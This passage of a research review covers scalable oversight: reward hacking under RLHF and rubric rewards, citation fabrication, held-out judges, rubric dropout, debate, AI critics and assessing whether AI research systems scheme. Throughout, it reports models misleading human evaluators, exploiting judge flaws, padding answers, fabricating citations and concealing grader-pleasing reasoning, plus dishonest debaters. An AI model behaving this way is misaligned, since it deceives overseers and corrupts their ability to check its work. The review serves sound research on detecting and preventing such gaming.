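Part of this result comes from how the researchers set up the training. Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts). They found that on the reading task, the reward model never saw the passage, so it could reward an argument only for sounding convincing. The model being trained saw a cut-off passage, which in about 86–88% of examples lacked enough information to answer the question.

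The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, full passages and a newer language model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment. When they kept the newer model but removed the text again, accuracy stayed near chance. The missing text therefore explains most of the difference in what the models learned. But the critics tested only one of the three setups and didn't repeat the study with people.

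Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, because people with little time can't check long sources either. Their reply appears in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong.

The critics are right that a careful developer wouldn't train a model this way, and the effect would probably be smaller in ordinary training. But they accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The evaluators had the passage and the trained model still fooled them more often, so their verdicts count as evidence. A reward that can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones is also plausible, and it is the main reason for checking what an AI considered instead of its answer.

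### Rewards for quotations and citations

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022) describes GopherCite, which backs its answers with quotations meant to make the answers easier to verify. A program checked that each quotation matched its source word for word, and people rated whether it supported the answer. The developers used those ratings as a reward, and the ratings improved a great deal. *WebGPT* (2021), in which a model answered questions using a web browser, also relied on people to demonstrate the task and compare answers.

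Neither of GopherCite's checks would catch selective quotation. The asthma patient's chart might include the words "speaks in full sentences". A chatbot could quote them exactly, and they would support its advice to wait a day. A rater who saw only the quotation and the advice might approve both without learning that the same chart records a raised pCO2. Rewarding the model for such approval would encourage it to quote whatever best supports the answer it has already chosen. GopherCite's developers called quotation "just one tool" and said its limitations needed much more research.

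Rewarding only the final answer has problems too. In *Chaining the Evidence*, Zhang, Lv and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions by finding a chain of facts on the web. On questions with about ten facts each, an agent rewarded only for correct answers learned to work from the last few clues and skip the rest. It cited fewer pages than before training, and the number of facts it both supported and linked to its answer fell from 4.5 to 4.0.

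The researchers then added a reward for evidence. A fact counted only if the agent named the people or things involved, cited pages that supported it, and connected it to the answer through other supported facts. With this reward, the number of supported and linked facts rose to 5.2. When the researchers dropped the connection requirement, a smaller agent learned to collect true facts unrelated to its answer, and its accuracy on BrowseComp, a hard search test, fell from 17.5% to 15.1%.

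The agents received the evidence reward, which credits a useful search, only when their answer was correct. When the researchers also gave it for wrong answers, the smaller agent's accuracy fell to 13.3%.

A reward that counts citations without checking the sources would be even easier to exploit. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) asked 12 open models 900 questions about law, science and medicine. Some were base models, which only predict text, and others had been post-trained to act as assistants. The fabrication rate was 56.7% in the post-trained models and 4.8% in the base models. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models, and the effect differed between the two groups by 47.8 percentage points.

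Naboulsi also trained a simple model to judge answers by surface features of their citations, without checking whether the sources existed. It preferred the post-trained models' answers 86% of the time, because they cited more. This shows that a grader like this would reward fabrication, but not that the models' actual training rewarded it. The post-trained models may instead have been following the instruction to provide citations. Naboulsi's answer to whether rewards cause fabrication is "possibly, but not proven", because the study never varied the reward during training.

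### How models exploit rubrics

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied two ways rubric rewards can fail. The judge may give credit for a criterion that the answer doesn't meet, or the answer may meet the criteria and still be bad.

To measure the judge's mistakes, the researchers trained small models on medical and science questions and had three stronger models check its grading. At regular intervals, they took the criteria the judge had newly begun to credit and calculated the share that all three checkers rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%.

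The judges mostly made mistakes a hurried person might make. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, or gave credit for something the answer implied but didn't state. In about a fifth of cases, they gave credit to an answer that was merely on the right topic. A judge making this last mistake confuses topical relevance with situational relevance, and would accept a general remark about blood gases when the rubric requires one about this patient's pCO2.

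The more serious problem appeared with the stronger judge. The three checkers preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they judged without the rubrics. On a seven-point scale, training raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

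The rubrics may explain this, because criteria that reward an answer for containing something made up 90.2% of their weight, while those that check for errors or unwanted content made up 8.6%. An answer can gain points by including a relevant fact and lose almost none by including ten irrelevant ones. If it listed every reading on the asthma patient's chart, it would satisfy any criterion that rewards mentioning a particular reading. A reviewer looking only for omissions would approve of it, even though the important readings might be hard to find.

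This explanation is plausible but untested, because Mahmoud and colleagues didn't train a model on a more balanced rubric. The checkers were also language models, which could share a bias against long answers.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known flaws in a judge to see which ones a model exploits soonest. The judge gave a bonus for an irrelevant feature, such as certain words or self-praise in the answer. In six of eight runs, the model learned to exploit the flaw, starting between training steps 68 and 478.

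How soon the model began exploiting the feature depended on how common it already was in good answers compared with bad ones. In three runs, good and bad answers were about equally likely to have the feature early in training, and the model was exploiting it by step 116. In two others, the odds of a good answer having it were about half those of a bad one, and exploitation began after step 450. Six runs is a small sample, but the pattern makes sense because training that rewards good answers also reinforces whatever comes with them. Mentioning important facts usually goes with good work, so a model may quickly learn to mention them, whether or not it learns to use them.

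### Defences

#### Keeping a judge out of training

The most direct way to notice exploitation is to use a second judge whose scores never affect the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models with GPT-4o mini as the judge and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade their answers every 20 steps. On a hard set of medical questions, the scores from both judges rose at first. The score from Sonnet peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o mini kept rising to 72%.

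If one score falls while the other rises, that is better evidence of exploitation than the size of the gap between them, because one judge being consistently stricter could explain the gap but not the opposite movement. It isn't proof, since the stronger judge may also make different errors as the answers change.

A developer could train with the stronger judge, but it costs about 20 times as much. It is cheaper to check the model with it occasionally and stop training when its score peaks. Mahmoud and colleagues found a possible substitute that needs no outside judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This difference shrinks as the model absorbs the rubric. When the model was trained with the weak judge, the difference stopped shrinking partway through, at about the time the checkers'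 scores peaked. This measure can't reveal a fault in the rubric itself.

A judge kept out of training also becomes less useful if developers keep adjusting their methods to raise its scores. Parry and colleagues suspected that search researchers had done something similar by reusing one set of relevance judgments for years. Using the judge's scores to decide when to stop training optimizes for them only slightly, but using them to choose among hundreds of training methods would do so much more.

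#### Changing the criteria

Yang and colleagues also tried removing a random 30% or 50% of the criteria at each step, so that no single trick always earned a reward. Scores still declined later in training, but by less. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak with the full rubric and 16.4 points with half of the criteria removed. The peaks were similar, so stopping training at the peak would have achieved most of the same benefit.

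Random removal works badly if several criteria measure the same thing. If three criteria reward an answer for being well organised, and each has a 50% chance of removal, all three disappear together only 12.5% of the time. Removing similar criteria as a group raises this to 50%, and it improved the results further.

Developers can also add new criteria during training. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) had a language model compare several answers to the same question and add criteria for strengths or faults that the rubric didn't cover. For example, a new criterion can penalise answers that copy retrieved text word for word to make their citations look precise. Without the added criteria, average scores on three tests were up to 2 points lower. The added criteria also rewarded useful information that the model had newly found, so it isn't clear how much of the benefit came from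 discouraging tricks.

*RubricArmor* (2026) proposes repairing faulty criteria before training begins, which could be combined with these methods.

#### Penalising padding

Zhang and colleagues counted at most 20 cited pages per answer, to stop agents from earning rewards by citing huge numbers of pages. A limit like this is easy to enforce, but it doesn't distinguish useful pages from useless ones. Negative criteria can make that distinction if someone thinks of the fault in advance or notices it during training. Mahmoud and colleagues point out that listing what an answer should contain is easier than listing all the ways it could be misleading or bloated.

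#### Leaving the reasoning alone

A model's written reasoning can reveal that it is trying to please a grader. Naboulsi describes an experiment in which Qi and colleagues (2026) trained a model on 80 tasks with exploitable rewards. They flagged reasoning about pleasing the grader in 27% of episodes. Yet on an automated audit and many standard behavioural tests, the model seemed as well behaved overall as before training.

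The approval example applies to reasoning as well as to answers. Penalising a model for reasoning about how to please the grader could teach it to stop mentioning the grader while still trying to please it, and developers would lose the sign that had alerted them. Models can exploit a cue without mentioning it, as they did in Yanda Chen's experiment with planted hints. If developers want the reasoning to warn people, it is safer not to reward the model for how that reasoning looks.

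### Does it help if omissions are cheap to check?

Someone might reply that exploitation is a problem mainly when checking takes a lot of work. If reviewers can easily see that a fact is missing, the simplest way for a model to gain approval is to include it.

Several of the experiments support this. Giving both models the full passage in the reading task led to better answers instead of more persuasive wrong ones. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for being correct, it misled people far less often. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, overall quality fell by 2.26 points on medical questions with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. On science questions, it fell by 1.65 points with the weak judge and by 0.31 with the strong one.

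Some omissions are easy to check. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a reward in which a judge decides whether each claim without a citation needs one. Claims that need one get no credit for support. The judge can see the claim that lacks a source, so it doesn't have to think of a missing fact.

But quality still fell with the strong judge, even though it could tell fairly well whether an answer met the listed criteria. The answers became worse in ways that the rubric hardly covered. This fits the argument in Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues' *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) that optimising for approval leaves the errors reviewers are least likely to catch. Similarly, in the programming task, tests were easy to run, but wrong programs passed the evaluators' tests and failed others.

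The original example, in which 40 of every 100 answers are unsound, can show how much an easy check could help. Suppose 20 of the unsound answers ignore a fact on the reviewers' checklist, and the other 20 have faults it doesn't cover. Training makes the second group more convincing, so 15 of them pass. If the model also learns to consider the listed fact, the first 20 answers become sound. Reviewers then approve 95 answers, of which 80 are sound. That is 84%, much better than the original 67%, and the model really has improved.

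Now suppose the model learns only to mention the listed fact and gives the same advice as before. The first 20 answers pass the checklist but are still unsound. Reviewers again approve 95 answers, but only 60 of them, or 63%, are sound.

The approval rate is 95% in both cases, so a reviewer can't tell from it which of the two happened. To find out, the reviewer would have to change the fact and run the model again, which is much more work than checking whether the answer mentions the fact.

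## Which procedures make these judgments more reliable?

Reviewers' verdicts can be unreliable because reviewers disagree with each other, because they never think of a missing fact, or because the AI's answer makes its faults hard to see. Most procedures address only one of these problems. For example, averaging ten reviewers' verdicts reduces the effect of their disagreements but doesn't help if all ten fail to notice that a chatbot ignored the asthma patient's pCO2.

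### Several assessors and an adjudicator

Suppose two assessors each get 20% of yes-or-no verdicts wrong, and their errors are independent. They disagree on 32% of items and are both wrong on 4%. If a third person always settles the disagreements correctly, the final error rate is 4%. If that person is also wrong 20% of the time, the rate is 4% + 0.2 × 32% = 10.4%, the same as a majority vote of three. An adjudicator needs better knowledge than the assessors to improve on a third vote, or authority over what counts as relevant, like the senior lawyer who decided appeals in TREC's mock lawsuits.

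Assessors often make the same mistakes. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had 475 people use online research to judge whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. Each sentence received five or six verdicts on average. Individual verdicts were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%. If the errors had been independent and every sentence equally difficult, a vote of five would have been right about 90% of the time. Some sentences evidently misled most of the people who checked them. An adjudicator who reviewed only split votes would miss any sentence that misled everyone.

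### Using confidence

Jain and colleagues also tested a way to decide which cases to send to people. They built an AI fact-checker and ran it 50 times on each sentence. They measured its confidence as the share of usable runs that reached its most common verdict. The fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time, more often than the majority vote. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it was right only 60.5% of the time, compared with 71.3% for people. Sending only those sentences to people raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

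The researchers then showed people some of the fact-checker's work on the difficult sentences. When people saw its explanation, verdict and confidence, they relied on the fact-checker too much. When they saw only its search results and quotations, overall accuracy rose to 91.3%, which implies that people judged about 85% of the difficult sentences correctly. This benefit disappeared as people gained practice, and the more leading kinds of help then made them less accurate.

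Another approach is to give confident people's votes more weight. If errors are independent, the best weight for someone who is right with probability *p* is log(*p* / (1 − *p*)). Someone who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, enough to outvote five people who are right 60% of the time and get 0.41 each. This helps only if confidence matches accuracy. Someone who claims to be right 90% of the time but is right only 60% would outvote five equally accurate colleagues who correctly reported 60%. Weighting would do little for the small LLM assessors, whose average confidence was above 95% both when they were right and when they were wrong.

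### Critiques written by AI

A critique can point out a missing fact that no reviewer noticed. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites experiments in which critiques by language models helped people find flaws in summaries and computer code, although the critics sometimes described problems that did not exist. One critic, CriticGPT, outperformed individual people, but according to Jain and colleagues, people working with CriticGPT did no better than CriticGPT alone.

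Even a fairly good critic can raise more false alarms than valid objections. Suppose 10 of 100 answers omit something important, and a critic finds 8 of these omissions but also objects to 18 of the 90 sound answers. Of its 26 objections, 69% are false alarms, and a reviewer who accepted every objection would reject more sound answers than flawed ones.

Some false alarms are easy to dismiss. If the critic objects that an answer ignored a pCO2 of 46, the reviewer can check in seconds whether the reading is on the chart and whether the answer mentions it. An objection that the answer ignored the patient's travel history is harder to assess, because it may be true and still not matter. The reviewer has to judge whether the history is relevant, and other reviewers might well disagree.

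### Debate

In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. Irving and colleagues proposed this in 2018 as a way to supervise systems with more knowledge than their judges. Each debater helps its own case by raising facts the other left out. If one argues that the asthma patient can wait because they speak in full sentences, the other can point to the raised pCO2 and a peak flow at 62% of the patient's best. The judge still has to decide how much these readings matter, but doesn't have to think of them unprompted. Debate doesn't supply facts that neither debater raises, and two copies of the same model will probably miss many of the same ones.

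In early experiments by Michael and colleagues (2023) and Khan and colleagues (2024), the debaters could read a passage that the judge couldn't. Judges were more accurate after a debate than after a "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, perhaps because each debater had an opponent who could reply.

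Part of debate's advantage came from revealing evidence. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that in the consultancies Michael and colleagues ran with people, many of the judges' errors arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence. Debate's advantage was smaller when judges could read the passage themselves. The comparison also favoured debate because consultants had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, which an ordinary adviser wouldn't do.

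#### Adding a critic for a weaker judge

Elasky and colleagues tested debate without hiding anything from the judge or forcing anyone to defend a wrong answer. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it. A critic, using the same model, said whether it agreed and why. A weaker model, given the problem, the solution and the arguments, judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison condition had no critic. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, whose answers a program can check.

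The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages two F1 scores, one for recognising correct solutions and one for recognising incorrect ones. A judge that approved everything would score zero on the second. The table also shows the share of correct verdicts for which judges did their own checking.

| Task | Strong model | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with critic | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
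|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points | 82% | 31% |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points | 67% | 53% |

With a simpler prompt, the gain in the first row fell to 7.3 points. The changes in the last two rows could easily be due to chance.

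The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge tested what it said. In the two failed pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge often summarised the critic's opinion instead of checking it. These problems occurred together, so five pairings can't show which mattered more.

In the successful pairings, critics led judges to approve 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions, while judges rejected correct solutions about as often as before. But a judge can test an objection to a program by working through an example, which isn't possible when the objection is that an answer ignored something relevant.

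Letting the models reply to each other made no measurable difference. In the successful pairings, judges who saw only the solution and the critic's first statement agreed 94% to 99% of the time with judges who saw the full debate. At least for these tasks, a single critique gets the same result with less work.

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of debating. The weakest judge did 6.3% better on average than with debate, but two stronger judges did 3.7% and 2.8% worse. The result comes from one pair of models, but it suggests that weak judges find adversarial debate hard to follow.

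#### Debates with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested whether debate can correct people's false beliefs. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments. Each judge chose between a true and a false statement, read the debate, and chose again. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic.

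The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, but fell from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy, a change that could easily be due to chance. If 92 people judged debates, which would fit these percentages, the margin of error on the 57.6% is about 10 points, and guessing would give 50%. The experiment is reasonable evidence that debate corrects false beliefs, but it doesn't show that people who read a debate do much better than guessing.

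A weighted vote of several people's verdicts had the highest accuracy, which rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. The weighted vote gained 19 points and single judges gained 16, a difference too small to credit to the weighting.

Language models benefited less reliably as judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though the fall may be due to chance. When panels of similar judges discussed a case, a minority with the right answer gave in more often than a minority with the wrong one. The reverse happened in more varied panels. Discussion can therefore make a panel agree without making it more accurate.

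#### Debaters who mislead

A debater can also win by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. UK AISI describes experiments at OpenAI in which dishonest debaters won by using ambiguous language or arguments with hard-to-find flaws. The researchers proposed cross-examination as a remedy for ambiguity, because it lets one debater pin down what the other means.

The evidence on training models through debate is mixed. In one study that Carro and colleagues cite, training debaters against a weaker judge improved accuracy in mathematics, but the debaters also learned to exploit the judge. In another, debate training led to less exploitation than ordinary training on an AI's feedback. A debate opponent may therefore limit the kind of persuasion that Wen and colleagues found in models trained on human approval, but doesn't prevent it entirely.

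### Evidence that a judge lists and then overrules

Critiques and debates can put every relevant fact before a judge, but the judge may still disregard some. In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) gave language models factual claims with evidence and let them answer that the evidence supported the claim, refuted it, conflicted, or was insufficient. The main test used 150 claims whose evidence was labelled as conflicting in the dataset.

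One claim was that face masks cause hypoxia, a lack of oxygen. The evidence refuted this for healthy people but included a qualification about patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. A panel of three models answered that the evidence refuted the claim, with an average confidence of 96%.

Xu then tested four newer models individually. In a second version of the task, each model listed the evidence for and against the claim before giving its verdict.

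| Judge | One-sided verdicts on the 150 claims | One-sided verdicts after listing evidence | Of these, judge had listed opposing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 44 | 27 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 | 33 | 23 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72 | 58 | 27 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 32 | 37 | 13 |

Listing the evidence reduced one-sided verdicts for three of the four models. But in about two-thirds of their remaining one-sided verdicts, Terra and Sonnet 5 had listed evidence for the other side. A reviewer who checked only whether the model had considered both sides would have approved those verdicts.

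Some of these verdicts may have been right, since strong evidence can outweigh a minor qualification and nobody has independently confirmed the dataset's "conflicting" labels. However, the instructions included a rule against reducing a conflicting case to a one-sided verdict, along with three worked examples. With neutral instructions, one-sided verdicts rose to between 59% and 64% of the claims.

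Voting and confidence only partly solved the problem. The original panel gave one-sided verdicts on 28 of the 150 claims, and complete votes were available for 27 of them. In 13 of those 27, two models outvoted a third that had not taken a side. An adjudicator who reviewed split votes could have caught these 13, but not the other 14, in which all three models agreed.

Letting a single "conflicting" vote decide the outcome reduced the unjustified one-sided verdicts from 28 to 15, but it also lowered the panel's accuracy on claims with one-sided evidence from 78% to 67%. Accepting a one-sided verdict only if average confidence was at least 90% left 16 of the 28 unjustified verdicts and lowered that accuracy to 65%. Confidence was a poor filter because it averaged 90% for the unjustified verdicts and 93% for the correct ones.

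### Breaking a hard question into parts

A reviewer who can't judge a whole question may be able to judge smaller parts of it. Bowkis and colleagues examine how much this could help with a plan for AI systems to do most of the research on making their successors safe. That research would have to include estimating whether the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective.

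Some parts of that question would be easy to check, such as whether an experiment's code runs correctly. Others would still require judgments of relevance. For example, researchers may experiment on a "model organism", a model they have deliberately given a flaw to study it. Somebody has to decide how relevant the results are to whether a more advanced system is scheming. A wrong decision could invalidate every safety assessment that relies on the experiment.

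Existing oversight methods assume that one person can judge each part of a question correctly, but Bowkis and colleagues expect experts to disagree about some parts. Breaking up the question still helps if the parts are easier to judge than the whole. Bowkis and colleagues do not establish how often this is true in safety research.

They expect AI-written research to contain errors that reviewers miss, partly because AI systems are trained for approval and partly because these systems may make mistakes that people wouldn't. For instance, a research agent might put the word "scheming" in the name of a test file and so reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested.

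Even correct judgments about each piece of evidence can lead to the wrong conclusion if the pieces depend on the same assumption. Suppose we start out thinking there is a 50% chance that a system is scheming. Ten studies then give reassuring results, each twice as likely if the system isn't scheming. If the studies are independent, the odds against scheming become 2¹⁰ to 1, and the probability of scheming falls to about 0.1%. But suppose that, after seeing the results, there is still a 10% chance that all ten rest on a false assumption and tell us nothing. The probability is then

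0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 50% ≈ 5%

which is about 50 times as high. Reviewers who judged the studies one at a time could be right about how relevant each one is and still miss this. AI systems with the same training may be especially likely to share assumptions, and so may the people who review their work.

#### Two ways forward

Bowkis and colleagues see two ways to train AI systems for such work. One is generalisation, which means training a system on tasks that people can check and relying on the skill to carry over to harder ones. For example, a system might learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it can then design a good one. But researchers can't measure whether the skill has carried over unless they can judge the harder task. The training also can't be better than the existing tests, which may not measure honesty well.

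The other is to improve the oversight itself. Developers could choose and train reviewers more carefully, have AI systems point out their important decisions, or organise structured discussion among experts. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that these steps would be enough, because human judgment has limits. They call for new methods for combining uncertain judgments about overlapping evidence, which debate and similar methods don't yet do well.

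Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, automate only research that benchmarks can score, so people don't have to judge each result. Their AI agents looked for training methods to reduce ten known problems, such as deception and flattery. For every problem, the best method also improved results on a benchmark the agents had not seen. People still have to decide whether a benchmark for deception is relevant to how a more capable model will behave.

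Two earlier essays were more hopeful about automation. In *Alignment is not solved*, Jan Leike expects automated researchers to emerge through many small improvements to current models, so that safeguards can improve along with them, but accepts that tasks requiring research judgment may still slow the work. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes first automating the research that experiments or formal methods can check, then using the results to help automate the rest safely. Both approaches would give researchers more practice before they face the hardest judgments, but methods that worked on checkable research might not work on those judgments.

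Reviewers could also respond to hidden errors by trusting AI-written research less. That would protect them from some mistakes, but they would benefit less from good research because they couldn't tell it from bad research.

### Experiments not yet done

In its cognitive science agenda, UK AISI asks whether weighting people's ratings by confidence, pooling them, or letting raters talk to each other first would improve a model trained on those ratings. Carro et al. and Jain et al. answer only part of this question, because they measured the accuracy of the verdicts in their experiments but didn't train a model on them.

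Another question in the agenda is whether raters should take more time over each answer, which would mean fewer ratings. The earlier formula for how random errors multiply the number of verdicts needed, 1/(1 − 2*e*)², gives a rough estimate of the trade-off. If doubling the time per verdict reduces errors from 30% to 20%, the multiplier falls from 6.25 to 2.78. Raters then need fewer than half as many verdicts, so the extra time is worthwhile. If it reduces errors only from 20% to 15%, the multiplier falls by less than half, from 2.78 to 2.04, and raters would do better to work faster. This calculation ignores errors that raters share, which extra time might reduce but extra verdicts would not.

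Other proposed experiments would test whether people can learn more by questioning a model, and which questions help most. UK AISI also wants to know how well human auditors stay alert when nearly everything they see is fine. Reviewers looking for rare but serious omissions would also have to stay alert through many cases with nothing wrong.

Bowkis and colleagues suggest running experiments like these on tasks that experts can judge and other people can't, so that researchers know the right answer. For example, researchers could ask lay reviewers what a chatbot's advice to an asthma patient left out, and give some of them an AI critic. They could then compare the reviewers' answers with a list of what the advice should consider, which lung specialists had made before seeing it.
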